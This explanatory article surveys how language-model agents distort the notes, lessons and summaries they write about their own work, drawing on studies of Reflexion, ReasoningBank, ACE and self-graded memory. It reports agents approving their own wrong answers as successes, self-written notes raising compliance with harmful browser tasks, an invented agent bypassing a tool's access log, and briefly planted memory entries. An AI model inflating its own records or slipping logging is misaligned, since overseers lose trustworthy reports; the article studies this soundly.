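# Distortions in what language-model agents record about their own experience

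## What do language-model agents record about their own experience?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It runs commands, opens web pages, edits files and reads the results. Many agents now also write about what they did. They write lessons after a task, a summary when a session grows too long, or a file of notes about a project. The same model reads these texts in later sessions and acts on them.

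An episode is one bounded stretch of an agent's activity, such as a single task or session, and its transcript is the raw record of every action, observation and message. A note is any text the agent writes about an episode for later sessions, and a lesson is a note that states what to do in future. Notes are far shorter than transcripts, so they always leave things out, which is not a fault in itself. A recording distortion is a difference between what a reader would conclude from a note and what the episode supports, whether it comes from what the note contains or from what it omits.

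### Why an agent with fixed weights needs notes

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Language-model agents keep their weights fixed while they work. They can therefore use information from last week only if it is in the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once, and a new session starts with none of that information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that has no memory, so every Monday it rediscovers the layout of the same codebase and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

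Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the usual remedy as

$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$

where x is the new task, M(x) the notes that the system retrieves for it, θ the weights and y the output. θ never moves. Everything such an agent learns from experience is in M, and M reaches the model as text placed next to the task. This has a real advantage, since a person can open a file of notes and delete a line, which nobody can do with weights. The drawback is that a wrong note arrives in exactly the same form as a right one. Du points out that the process also feeds on itself: the agent's decisions settle what goes into memory, memory shapes the next decisions, and so one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

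### One failed export, in five steps

In an invented case, an office agent has to export a customer table of 80,000 rows to a shared drive. The export tool runs for a minute and times out. The agent tries once more and gets the same error. Forty lines earlier, the transcript contains a notice that the drive is under maintenance until six o'clock. The agent reports the failure and the session ends.

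The agent first selects what to keep from the transcript, which is thousands of words long, for a note of two sentences. It includes the time-outs and the size of the table, and leaves out the maintenance notice.

The model then interprets the episode by reading it and drawing a conclusion, a step the literature often calls reflection. In the transcript, either the notice or the size of the table could explain the time-out. Because the notice is gone, the agent concludes that the table's size was the cause.

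The agent then writes down the lesson: "The export tool times out on large tables. Split them first." It doesn't record the date or that the lesson is based on two consecutive attempts.

A month later the store holds thirty such notes, and the agent consolidates them, rewriting them into fewer, more general entries. This can work well. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the agent consolidates the three records into a single recorded preference for day-month-year. But in the invented case, the agent writes "The export tool is unreliable; avoid it."

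Finally, the agent reads the entry in a new session, where it has to export 200 rows. The export tool would finish the job in a second, but the agent writes its own script instead, bypassing the tool's access log. Nothing in the original transcript supports that choice. The lesson has expanded from large tables to every export.

The first four steps happen at write time, when somebody could still compare the note with the transcript. The last happens at read time, and it can introduce errors even when the note is sound. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this part of the process on eleven current models. Each model wrote a lesson about a scripted run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model, given the full reliability log, then chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases with that lesson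 in memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. The rate with the lesson ranged from zero for three models to 39.1% for another. In three examples printed in the paper, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the fresh session applied that advice to the first choice of a new run. The study does not measure how often this misreading occurs.

### What the designs have the model write

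The designs differ mainly in when the model writes and what it is instructed to look for. Two systems from 2023 are no longer current, but later designs followed their pattern.

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5. Each character has a memory stream, a time-stamped list of what it perceives. The model rates the "likely poignancy" of every new entry from 1 to 10, and the prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. When a character has to act, the system chooses which memories to retrieve by weighting this score equally with recency and relevance. The model also reflects whenever the scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day.

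To reflect, the model in Park and colleagues' system receives the 100 latest records and names the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer. The system searches the memory stream with those questions. From the results, the model infers five insights and cites the numbers of the records that support each one. For example, it infers that a student called Klaus is dedicated to his research and cites four earlier records. The insights go into the same stream, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. The observations stay there too, and anyone can trace an insight back to its evidence. Even so, Park and colleagues list fabricated embellishments of memory among the most common errors.

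In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt the same task repeatedly. An evaluator scored each attempt. After a failure, the model received the transcript, the score and its earlier reflections, and wrote a new reflection on what went wrong and what it should have done. The score could be only pass or fail, so the model had to work out the cause itself. Attempts stopped at the first success, so the reflections were all about failures, and the agent's memory held only the last one to three. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

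In the Reflexion paper's own example, an agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then walks to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection afterward, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first, and records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes to desk 1, again takes the mug before touching the lamp, and succeeds. It needed the lamp's location, and the order it had blamed made no difference. Success after a reflection is therefore weak evidence that the reflection was right. Researchers still use the design, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps Reflexion's limit of three stored reflections.

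*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) records lessons from successes as well as failures. When a task ends, the same model that did the work judges from the transcript whether it succeeded, with no outside answer to check against. If it judges the attempt a success, the system instructs it to analyse why the attempt worked and summarise strategies that would transfer. If it judges the attempt a failure, the system instructs it to reflect on the causes and state lessons or ways to prevent a repeat. Either way, the model may write at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short content field. The system adds these to the store without pruning. For a new task, it finds the most similar past task and puts the title and content of that task's items into the agent's instructions. The store also keeps the old transcript, but the agent using the lesson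 does not see it.

The exact wording of the instructions may matter a good deal. Nakayashiki compared the instructions printed in the paper with those in the released code. Under the printed version, the model should leave out specific websites and queries and concentrate on general insights. Under the released failure instruction, it should preferably write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". Nakayashiki suggests, but has not tested, that a failure instruction of this kind presupposes that something went wrong in the run and so encourages a change of action. For the export, the correct lesson was to wait until six and change nothing. A model could still write that lesson under the failure instruction, but the instruction does not steer the model towards it.

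Such notes can still improve an agent's average performance, even if some of them are misleading. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Ouyang and colleagues report that agents with memory had success rates 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points higher than the same agents without it, across three models.

Deployed coding agents use looser instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of standing instructions written by the user and also keeps an "auto memory" that it writes itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, this memory is on by default and collects build commands, debugging insights, architecture notes, style preferences and work habits. The agent decides what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation. An index file loads at the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25KB, and the agent opens the more detailed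 files when it needs them, so an accurate entry can go unread.

The other text in daily use comes from compaction, which replaces a long session history with a summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends it for long-running agents and describes it as automatic once a conversation nears the limit of the context window. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude on Amazon's cloud service. A deprecated default prompt from Anthropic instructs the model to write in a way that "enables immediate resumption of the task". The default prompt in Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists what to include: the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. These are sensible things to record in the middle of a task, but an agent summarizing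 only to continue its work has little reason to keep a doubt about an earlier step, or a notice that seemed irrelevant when it appeared.

A conversation can also be compacted more than once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* covers conversations that start from a summary and grow long again, and it advises developers to write their own prompt when the default summary omits something needed later. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another method, which replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text. In the export case, this would remove the error message but keep the agent's remarks about it. OpenAI returns its compacted history in an encrypted form that is not meant for people to read, so outside researchers cannot compare it with the transcript and have to infer any distortion from what the agent does next.

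### Four distortions

Selective retention means that a note keeps some events and leaves out others in a way that makes the account misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. The export note had this flaw once it left out the maintenance notice. A store that holds mostly successes, or mostly grievances, has the same flaw on a larger scale.

An agent overgeneralises when it records a lesson that is broader than its episodes support. For example, two time-outs in one afternoon cannot establish how a tool handles large tables in general.

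A false memory is a record of something that did not happen. The export note would contain one if the agent had added that it also tested a small table and saw it fail. An invented cause also counts if the agent presents it as fact, and researchers have found such false diagnoses in Reflexion agents.

As an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory, the losses add up, even though each version may look like a fair summary of the one before. Du calls this summarisation drift. In Du's hypothetical example, an agent is told on day one never to call the production database directly, and the instruction survives the first compression but is gone by the third. Context collapse is the extreme case, in which a single rewrite discards most of the stored memory.

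These categories overlap. The note "Avoid the export tool" is an overgeneralisation, but it is also the result of a rewrite that dropped the words "large tables". Distinguishing the categories still helps with diagnosis. Comparing the first note with the transcript shows whether the agent overgeneralised at the outset, but finding what later rewrites removed requires comparing successive versions of the note.

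Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory, which is a separate problem with its own literature. A model can resist planted entries and still be misled by its own. Nakayashiki included a planted note that told the model, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool first. Kimi K3 followed it in none of 1,024 answers, but named the worse tool in 12.5% of cases after reading its own lesson about a chance failure. A test with planted notes alone would have missed this effect.

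### False beliefs, lost skills and changed values

A distorted note can change what an agent does in different ways. For example, the agent might avoid the export tool because its notes led it to believe, falsely, that the tool is unreliable. If it then sees the maintenance notice and a log of successful exports, it should start using the tool again.

Suppose the agent's notes contained the exact command for splitting a large table, and a rewrite shortened this to "split large tables". The agent still has the right plan but has lost the skill to carry it out.

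A value change, as used here, is a lasting shift in which aims an agent favours when they conflict. The shift must appear across unrelated tasks, and it must not be explained by a false belief or a lost skill. An example would be an agent that reads many stored notes praising exports finished without asking anyone, and then also puts finishing ahead of asking permission when it sends mail or makes payments, even with the facts and the rules in plain view. Because the model's weights are fixed, the change should last only as long as the agent keeps reading the notes that cause it.

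It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its notes have given it a false belief, a greater tendency to act, or a new skill. Zhao and colleagues let agents collect ReasoningBank notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On BrowserART, a benchmark of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of carrying them out rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the notes caused the increase. This looks like a shift towards acting over refusing, and no false belief is needed to explain it. But in some of the cases that flipped from safe to unsafe, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These gains in skill accounted for 5% of GPT-4o's flipped cases on BrowserART and 38.9% of Claude Sonnet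 4.5's on a benchmark of household tasks.

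## When do recording errors push in one direction instead of cancelling out?

If the errors in an agent's notes were random, some notes would make a tool look worse than it is and others would make it look better, so the notes as a whole, which may number in the hundreds, would be roughly right. A directional push is an effect of recording that keeps the same sign when someone repeats the process independently. It makes the agent too trusting every time, or too cautious every time, and writing more notes does not average it out.

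### Selection

Suppose a share p of an agent's episodes are successes. The agent keeps a note of each success with probability a and of each failure with probability b. On average, the share of successes among its stored notes is

$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$

If an agent has 70 successes and 30 failures, and records each success with probability 0.9 and each failure with probability 0.3, it will store about 63 notes of success and 9 of failure. Even if every note is accurate, successes will make up about 87.5% of its memory but only 70% of its experience.

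Rare events can fill a large share of an agent's memory if the agent is more likely to record them. If 5 episodes in 100 are unpleasant, and the agent records those with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.1, it stores on average 4 notes about unpleasant episodes and 9.5 about others. Unpleasant episodes then make up about 30% of its notes, though they were only 5% of what happened.

The bias depends only on the ratio of a to b, because selection multiplies the odds of success by a/b. In the first example, this turns odds of 7 to 3 into 7 to 1. An agent that kept a third as many notes of both kinds would have the same bias. A longer history doesn't reduce it. Chance moves the stored share by about 3 percentage points in either direction over 100 episodes and by about 0.3 over 10,000, but the excess of 17.5 points stays. If the agent later consolidates its notes and applies the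 same preference again, the odds rise to 21 to 1 and successes make up 95% of memory. The share of unpleasant episodes would rise from 30% to 77%.

Reflexion stored only failures, which does no harm if the agent uses the store as a list of mistakes to avoid. But selective notes can mislead an agent that treats them as a fair sample, for instance to judge how often a tool fails or how a user usually behaves. The agent could correct for the selection by dividing the stored odds by a/b, but only if it has some record of the episodes that left no note.

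### Small errors over many rewrites

Errors can also build up within a single note. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. Each change is small and happens to strengthen the preference, though equally careless rewriting could have weakened it.

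Suppose the strength of the stored preference is measured on a numerical scale, and each rewrite shifts it by an average amount m plus a random error with standard deviation s. After n rewrites, the average shifts add up to nm. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows more slowly. If they are independent, its typical size (the root mean square) is s times the square root of n. For example, two independent errors that are each equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1 sum to 0.2, 0, 0 or −0.2 with equal chance, so the typical size of their sum is about 0.14, or 0.1 times the square root of 2.

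With m = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the random part is five times the average shift in any one rewrite. The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Rewrites | Push (nm) | Spread (s√n) | Notes that end up stronger than they began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 98% |

The two are equal when n is (s/m)², here 25. At 100 rewrites the push is twice the spread.

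A researcher who looked at single rewrites could easily miss this push. With 20 rewrites, the standard error of the average is 0.022, which is larger than the push, and about 100 are needed for the push to be two standard errors above zero. Long chains of rewrites make the push easier to see, but a researcher needs several of them because a single chain can end up high by luck.

The arithmetic assumes that m is the same at every step, that the random errors are independent, and that nobody compares the note with the original record. Each of these assumptions can fail. A note that already reads "loves very spicy food" leaves little room for exaggeration, so the push should weaken near the top of the scale. If a model repeats its own mistakes, the errors are not independent, and the spread grows faster than the square root of the number of steps.

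The assumption a designer can most easily change is that the memory is never compared with the record. In Lam and colleagues' formal argument, each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, so T rewrites add at most Tε. If the system reconciles its memory with an unaltered log every N rewrites, the limit becomes roughly Nε, plus any error that remains after reconciliation. With the numbers in the table, a check every ten rewrites would hold the push to 0.2, below the random spread. Linear growth is the worst case, in which no errors cancel. The paper has no experiment and offers roughly linear growth in unchecked agents as a hypothesis for others to test. It also measures drift as the distance between the stored memory and the true record. This distance doesn't show the direction of the drift, so a preference that had grown and one that had faded could have the same score.

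### Drift without a direction

Recording errors may not push in any one direction. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a model in which alignment drift, or movement away from intended behaviour, is pure diffusion. The agent wanders at random, at a speed set by the variance of its experience, and diverges after about 1,000 simulated interactions. Chu credits this model to Lam and colleagues, but their paper contains no diffusion model or simulation, so the description rests on the survey alone.

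Diffusion, the case where m is zero, can still do harm. With s = 0.1, the spread after 1,000 steps is 3.2, which is more than the push reached at any point in the table. But as many agents drift up as down, so their average stays where it began. Doubling an agent's typical distance from the start takes four times as many steps under diffusion, but only twice as many under a steady push. Running many copies of the same agent should therefore distinguish diffusion from a steady push.

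A recent experiment on opinions gives some evidence against constant random wandering. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave agents committed positions on a contested policy issue and measured their stance over repeated rounds. When they ran five models without input from other agents, every agent kept its assigned side for 20 rounds. In discussion, GPT-4.1 agents kept the opposing clusters of opinion apart, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so partially, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned them. Agents therefore changed sides through discussion but not through repetition alone. However, 20 rounds is short, and an agent can drift some way without changing sides. Discussing an issue with other agents is also a different task from rewriting notes.

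### What a chain of learners converges on

If there is an average error m, something has to produce it. The clearest theoretical answer comes from work on how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain in which each learner hears sentences from the one before, infers the language behind them, and produces new sentences for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. It combines the prior with the data by Bayes' rule,

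$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$

where h is a hypothesis and d the data, and then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the result. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability. The language that started the chain makes no difference.

For the failed export, suppose a model's prior is 80% for "the tool is unreliable" and 20% for "the drive was down". Each session reads a one-line note from the session before, adopts one of the two explanations, and writes a new note that matches its explanation 80% of the time. A session that reads "the drive was down" considers the two explanations equally likely, because the note and the prior cancel out. A session that reads "the tool is unreliable" is 94% sure of it.

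If a session correctly blames the drive, the chance that the next session blames the tool is 59%. That chance rises to 74% one session later, then to 79%, and settles at 80%. If the chain starts with the wrong explanation, the chance of blaming the tool is 85% in the next session, then 81%, and again settles at 80%. At that point, 11.8% of chains switch from blaming the tool to blaming the drive in each step, and the same share switch the other way.

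The starting evidence is used only at the first step, while the prior influences every step. More accurate notes therefore slow the chain's approach to its long-run result but don't change that result. If the notes matched the writer's explanation 99% of the time, only 5% of chains would blame the tool after one handover, and reaching 40% would take about eleven handovers, but the share would still approach 80% in the long run.

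Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a chain of learners can preserve what it started with if each learner gets slightly more data than the last, with the amount growing as the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. A memory file with a fixed size limit can't meet this condition indefinitely.

Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis, instead of choosing each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, can exaggerate a slight bias. When the data fit two hypotheses equally well, such a learner chooses the one favoured by its prior every time. In a two-language example, Griffiths and Kalish found that a prior only just above one half produced the favoured language as often as a much stronger prior did. The amount of data also mattered. In their simulations with equal total prior weight on rule-governed and arbitrary vocabularies,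 the chain of learners produced only rule-governed languages when each learner heard one or two utterances. Arbitrary languages, which had lower individual priors, appeared only when learners heard three or more. A model that always produces its most likely text may resemble this kind of learner, in which case a slight tendency in the model could become a strong one in its notes.

Experiments with people support the main prediction. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), participants learned functions in a chain, and the chains converged on the learners' own biases. Chazelle and Wang describe an experiment that began with points scattered around a falling line. Each person saw the previous person's points and tried to reproduce them from memory. After nine rounds, the points lay along a rising line.

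*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, so the theorem does not directly prove anything about them. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners that do not use Bayes' rule behave similarly, and argues that imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce this behavior. It also cites experiments in which chains produced degenerate languages when nobody had to use the languages to communicate, and structured ones when somebody did. An agent's notes may likewise stay more accurate if a task fails whenever they are wrong. Telephone-game experiments with language models test the idea more directly.

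In their theorem, Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners are alike. This fits agents unusually well, because an agent with fixed weights is the same model in every session. They also assume that each learner sees only its predecessor's output. That is nearly true when an agent summarises its own summary, but it fits badly when the agent keeps working, because it then sees new evidence too.

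That evidence can greatly reduce the bias. Suppose the agent in the export example also gets one new clue about the tool in each session, and the clue is right 80% of the time. In the long run, the share of chains that wrongly blame the tool falls from 80% to 61%. With three independent clues per session, it falls to 30%. The prior still biases the notes, but new evidence counteracts it in every session. Results from repeated summarising with no new input are therefore likely to overstate the distortion in an agent that keeps checking its notes against new tasks.

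### Where the direction comes from

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that affects how readily a learner adopts a hypothesis. In an agent, this includes both the model's own tendencies and the instruction it writes under. The difference matters because a developer can rewrite an instruction in a minute but can't change a tendency that quickly.

If the bias comes from the model, it should persist when the instruction is reworded and appear even when good and bad episodes are evenly balanced, and it may change when a different model writes the notes. If it comes from the instruction, neutral wording should remove it and opposite wording may reverse it. For example, if an agent learned to switch tools under ReasoningBank's instruction to write recovery procedures, but not under a neutral instruction, the habit would come from the instruction.

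The remaining source is the episodes an agent experiences, and it is the easiest to mistake for chance. Suppose two copies of the same office agent have the same instruction, but one starts work in a week when the shared drive keeps going down and the other in a week without a fault. Both overgeneralise. The first learns to avoid the export tool, and the second learns that there is no need to check the tool's output. If a researcher replayed the first agent's week ten times, the agent would probably learn to avoid the tool in most of the replays, so its error is systematic, even though the second agent's error is in the opposite direction.

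In the table's terms, half of such agents would have an average error of +0.02 per rewrite and half −0.02. After 100 rewrites, one group would be around +2 and the other around −2. The average over all of them would be zero, which looks like diffusion, so a researcher who reported only that average would conclude that recording had no direction. Researchers can check for a direction by holding the episodes fixed, repeating the recording several times, and looking at each set of episodes separately. Averaging can also hide the effect of notes that push some agents toward leniency and others toward harshness.

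### How notes change the next episodes

In practice, an agent's notes also affect which episodes it has next, though the discussion so far has treated episodes as independent of the notes. Lam and colleagues describe an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple call to another program. Once the workaround is in memory as the normal procedure, the agent has no occasion to discover the simple way.

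An agent's records can mislead it in one direction even when every record is accurate. Suppose a tool works nine times in ten, and an agent truthfully records the first failure and then stops using the tool. After 20 opportunities to use it, 88% of such agents will have given it up. An agent that happens to succeed with a bad tool, however, will use it again and soon correct its mistake when the tool fails. Agents that are too pessimistic stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds, so most of the errors that last are errors of avoidance.

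In Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, a sink is a hypothesis that a chain can enter but never leave. When there are several sinks, the outcome depends on where the chain began, so the chain is no longer guaranteed to converge on the prior. For an agent that obeys a note never to use the export tool, that note is close to a sink. The agent could leave it by occasionally retrying the tool, because it would then see the tool work.

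An experiment that gives every agent the same finished transcript cannot show this effect. Nakayashiki's test, for instance, measured how a lesson changes the next action but not how that action changes later lessons. To measure the whole loop, a researcher must let the agents choose their own actions over many episodes and compare them with copies that have no notes or that read notes from someone else's work.

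## Do agents record their work as more successful than it was?

An agent will usually revise its opinion of a bad tool when the tool fails, but only if it notices the failure. Suppose the export tool finishes without an error but leaves out the last 5,000 of the 80,000 rows. The file is on the shared drive and opens, so the agent records a success, along with the settings it used. Nothing in the session contradicts the note. The next time somebody needs a table, the agent finds the record of a successful export and uses the same settings.

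A benchmark's answer key would catch the missing rows, but agents doing real work often have no answer key when they write their notes, so designs like ReasoningBank have the model grade its own episodes. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

### Wrong answers with good grades

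In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent stores its own grades in memory. Their agent stores each episode as a task, an answer and a grade. For a new task, it retrieves some old episodes, uses them to write an answer, grades that answer and stores the result. The agent never sees the correct answer, which the researchers use only afterwards to measure how far off the grades were.

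Let r be the grade the agent gives an answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and U the truth on the same scale. The inflation of one memory is b = r − U. The main measure is leniency, the share of its own wrong answers that the agent approves:

$\ell = P(r = 1 \mid U = 0)$

On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for all three.

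Leniency toward wrong answers doesn't by itself show that an agent overrates its work overall. On a two-point scale, a wrong answer can only be overrated, and the agent might underrate its right answers just as often. A second experiment measured both kinds of error using BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent has to turn into database queries. The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and rejected only 10% of its right ones. About 54% of its queries were right, so these rates imply that it recorded about 84% of all its queries as successes.

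The record can be much worse when the tasks are hard. Asadolahi and colleagues tested repairs on a set of 300 factual answers. Haiku 4.5 had approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those were right, so about nine in ten of the memories marked as good were wrong. The model had approved at least 45% of the wrong answers in this set, well above the 31% leniency reported for it, and the researchers do not reconcile the two figures.

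### From a grade to a repeated mistake

An inflated grade can affect later tasks by changing which memories the agent retrieves. Suppose a system retrieves each memory with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where Q is the stored grade and T sets how strongly the system favours high grades. Suppose also that T = 0.5 and the store holds 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the agent grades right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, wrong answers make up 1.5% of what it retrieves. If it grades all 100 answers 1, wrong answers make up 10%, nearly seven times as much. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that raising the grades of wrong memories by b can multiply their share by at most $e^{b/T}$, which is 7.4 in this example.

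The paper also reports that when memories were retrieved by grade, the most inflated wrong memories were reused most often. This is close to true by construction. U is zero for a wrong answer, so its inflation equals its grade, and retrieving by grade therefore favors the most inflated wrong memories.

The grade can also matter after retrieval. The BIRD agent, which copied a 2025 design called Memento, retrieved the four most similar past questions regardless of their grades, but showed those grades to the model that planned the query. The agent got 32% of new questions wrong when none of the four had a wrong answer marked as right, and 61% wrong when all four did. The relationship held separately among simple, moderate and challenging questions.

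Asadolahi and colleagues argue from this that the errors compound. In their model, wrong memories cause more wrong answers, the lenient grader approves most of those answers, and the share of approved memories that are wrong rises until it levels off. With the rates they measured, it should level off at 45%. They observed 42%, and the same calculation without the feedback gives 28%.

The match is less persuasive than it looks, because the same agent without any memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If an equally lenient grader had marked that agent's work, about 43% of the approved answers would have been wrong, even with no feedback from memory. The 28% figure comes from assuming that an agent with clean memories would fail on only 32% of all questions. But questions may be easier if the agent had answered their nearest neighbours correctly, for instance because they concern a database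 with a simple structure. Sorting questions into three levels of difficulty may not remove that difference.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers ran the same agent on the same questions in the same order, but lowered the stored grade of any memory that looked suspicious and left its text unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. The gain was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both confidence intervals exclude zero, so the grades influence later answers. However, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from stopping the agent from trusting bad examples and how much came from giving it labelled examples of mistakes.

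Even with its inflated grades, the agent did slightly better than it did with no memory (54.0% against 52.4%), so on BIRD, inflation reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it.

### Why a stronger grader may not repair it

The obvious remedy is to have a better model grade the memories again. Suppose the system moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way towards the second grader's verdict. If the second grader's own error on that memory is ν, the inflation that remains is

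$b' = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\nu$

If the second grader overrates every memory exactly as much as the first, then ν = b and the inflation stays at b for any α. A second grader therefore reduces the inflation only to the extent that its errors differ from the first grader's.

Asadolahi and colleagues tried several graders on the 300 answers from Haiku 4.5. The first column below is the correlation between a grader's verdicts and the truth, and the second is the correlation between its errors and Haiku's inflation. The last column is the correlation between the stored grades and the truth after correction, which was 0.22 before correction.

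| Second grader | Tracks the truth | Shares Haiku's errors | Stored grades after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Grader that retrieves outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

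The larger GPT models tracked the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors also overlapped more with Haiku's. Averaging them did not help, since the errors of the two strongest were highly correlated (0.69). When all three agreed, they were right 21% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because a model from another company may have much the same blind spots. The grader that looked for evidence elsewhere did not have this problem.

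Rescaling all the grades doesn't work either. If an agent lowers every grade by the same amount, its memories stay in the same order, and a wrong answer that was graded 1 still has the same grade as a right one that was graded 1.

These results come from one set of factual questions that Haiku mostly got wrong, so the correlations depend on a small number of right answers. Asadolahi and colleagues do not rule out that a second model could sometimes help. A stronger grader might do better on a task such as a calculation, where it can work out from the transcript whether the answer is right.

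For BIRD, the researchers used checks that need neither an answer key nor another model. They lowered a query's grade if it crashed, timed out, gave different results when run twice, or returned nothing for a question that should have an answer. They also lowered the grade if the query searched for a name that was not in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from an old example. These checks missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all queries. That is accurate enough for the correction to help. If lowering a bad memory's grade helps as much as lowering a good one's hurts, more than half of the flags have to be correct. A similar check for the export would compare the number of rows in the file with the number in the table.

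### When the agent knows the result and credits the wrong lesson

An agent can know whether it succeeded and still be wrong about which of its lessons helped. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* with playbooks, which are lists of lessons that an agent writes for itself and reads before every task. Most of their experiments used a system called ACE, in which a model reads the transcripts after each batch of training tasks, tags the lessons that played a part as helpful or harmful, and writes new ones. ACE merges near-duplicates but never deletes a lesson.

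The researchers had ACE write each playbook three times with the same model and training tasks, changing only the order of the tasks and the random sampling. They scored each playbook from 0 to 100 on new tasks. The benchmarks below are ALFWorld, the household game, and AppWorld, in which the agent writes code to operate everyday apps. When they scored the same playbook again, the result changed by at most 5 points.

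| Model and benchmark | No playbook | First playbook | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, sees each test result | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, sees only pass or fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld, sees only pass or fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |

In ALFWorld, agents scored higher with any of the three playbooks than with none, by 3 to nearly 23 points. In the second and fourth rows, the same procedure produced both useful and damaging playbooks, so an agent that writes only one cannot tell whether its playbook helps or harms.

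In the third row, by contrast, all three playbooks did serious damage. Pham and colleagues examined the first of them and traced most of the harm to a group of rules about ending a task. One requires the agent always to pass "a concrete, non-empty string" as its answer when it reports that it has finished. But many AppWorld tasks, such as deleting songs from a playlist, expect no answer, and the benchmark marks them as failed if the agent gives one. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of such tasks with these rules in its instructions, compared with 37.5% without them.

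The model that reviewed the transcripts tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with a report, so the rule applied whenever the agent succeeded, and the reviewing model could credit it for every success. Such a count reflects how often the agent uses a rule and how often the agent succeeds. Measuring any harm from the rule would require comparing the same tasks with and without it.

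The reviewing model was sometimes more accurate. The smaller Qwen model tagged most of its harmful rules as harmful, but ACE kept them anyway. Overall, though, the tags were only weakly related to the lessons' measured effect on success, with a rank correlation of 0.21 across 81 groups of lessons. When the researchers used the tags to cut playbooks to 40% of their length, the shortened playbook was still harmful in three of the four settings where the first one was.

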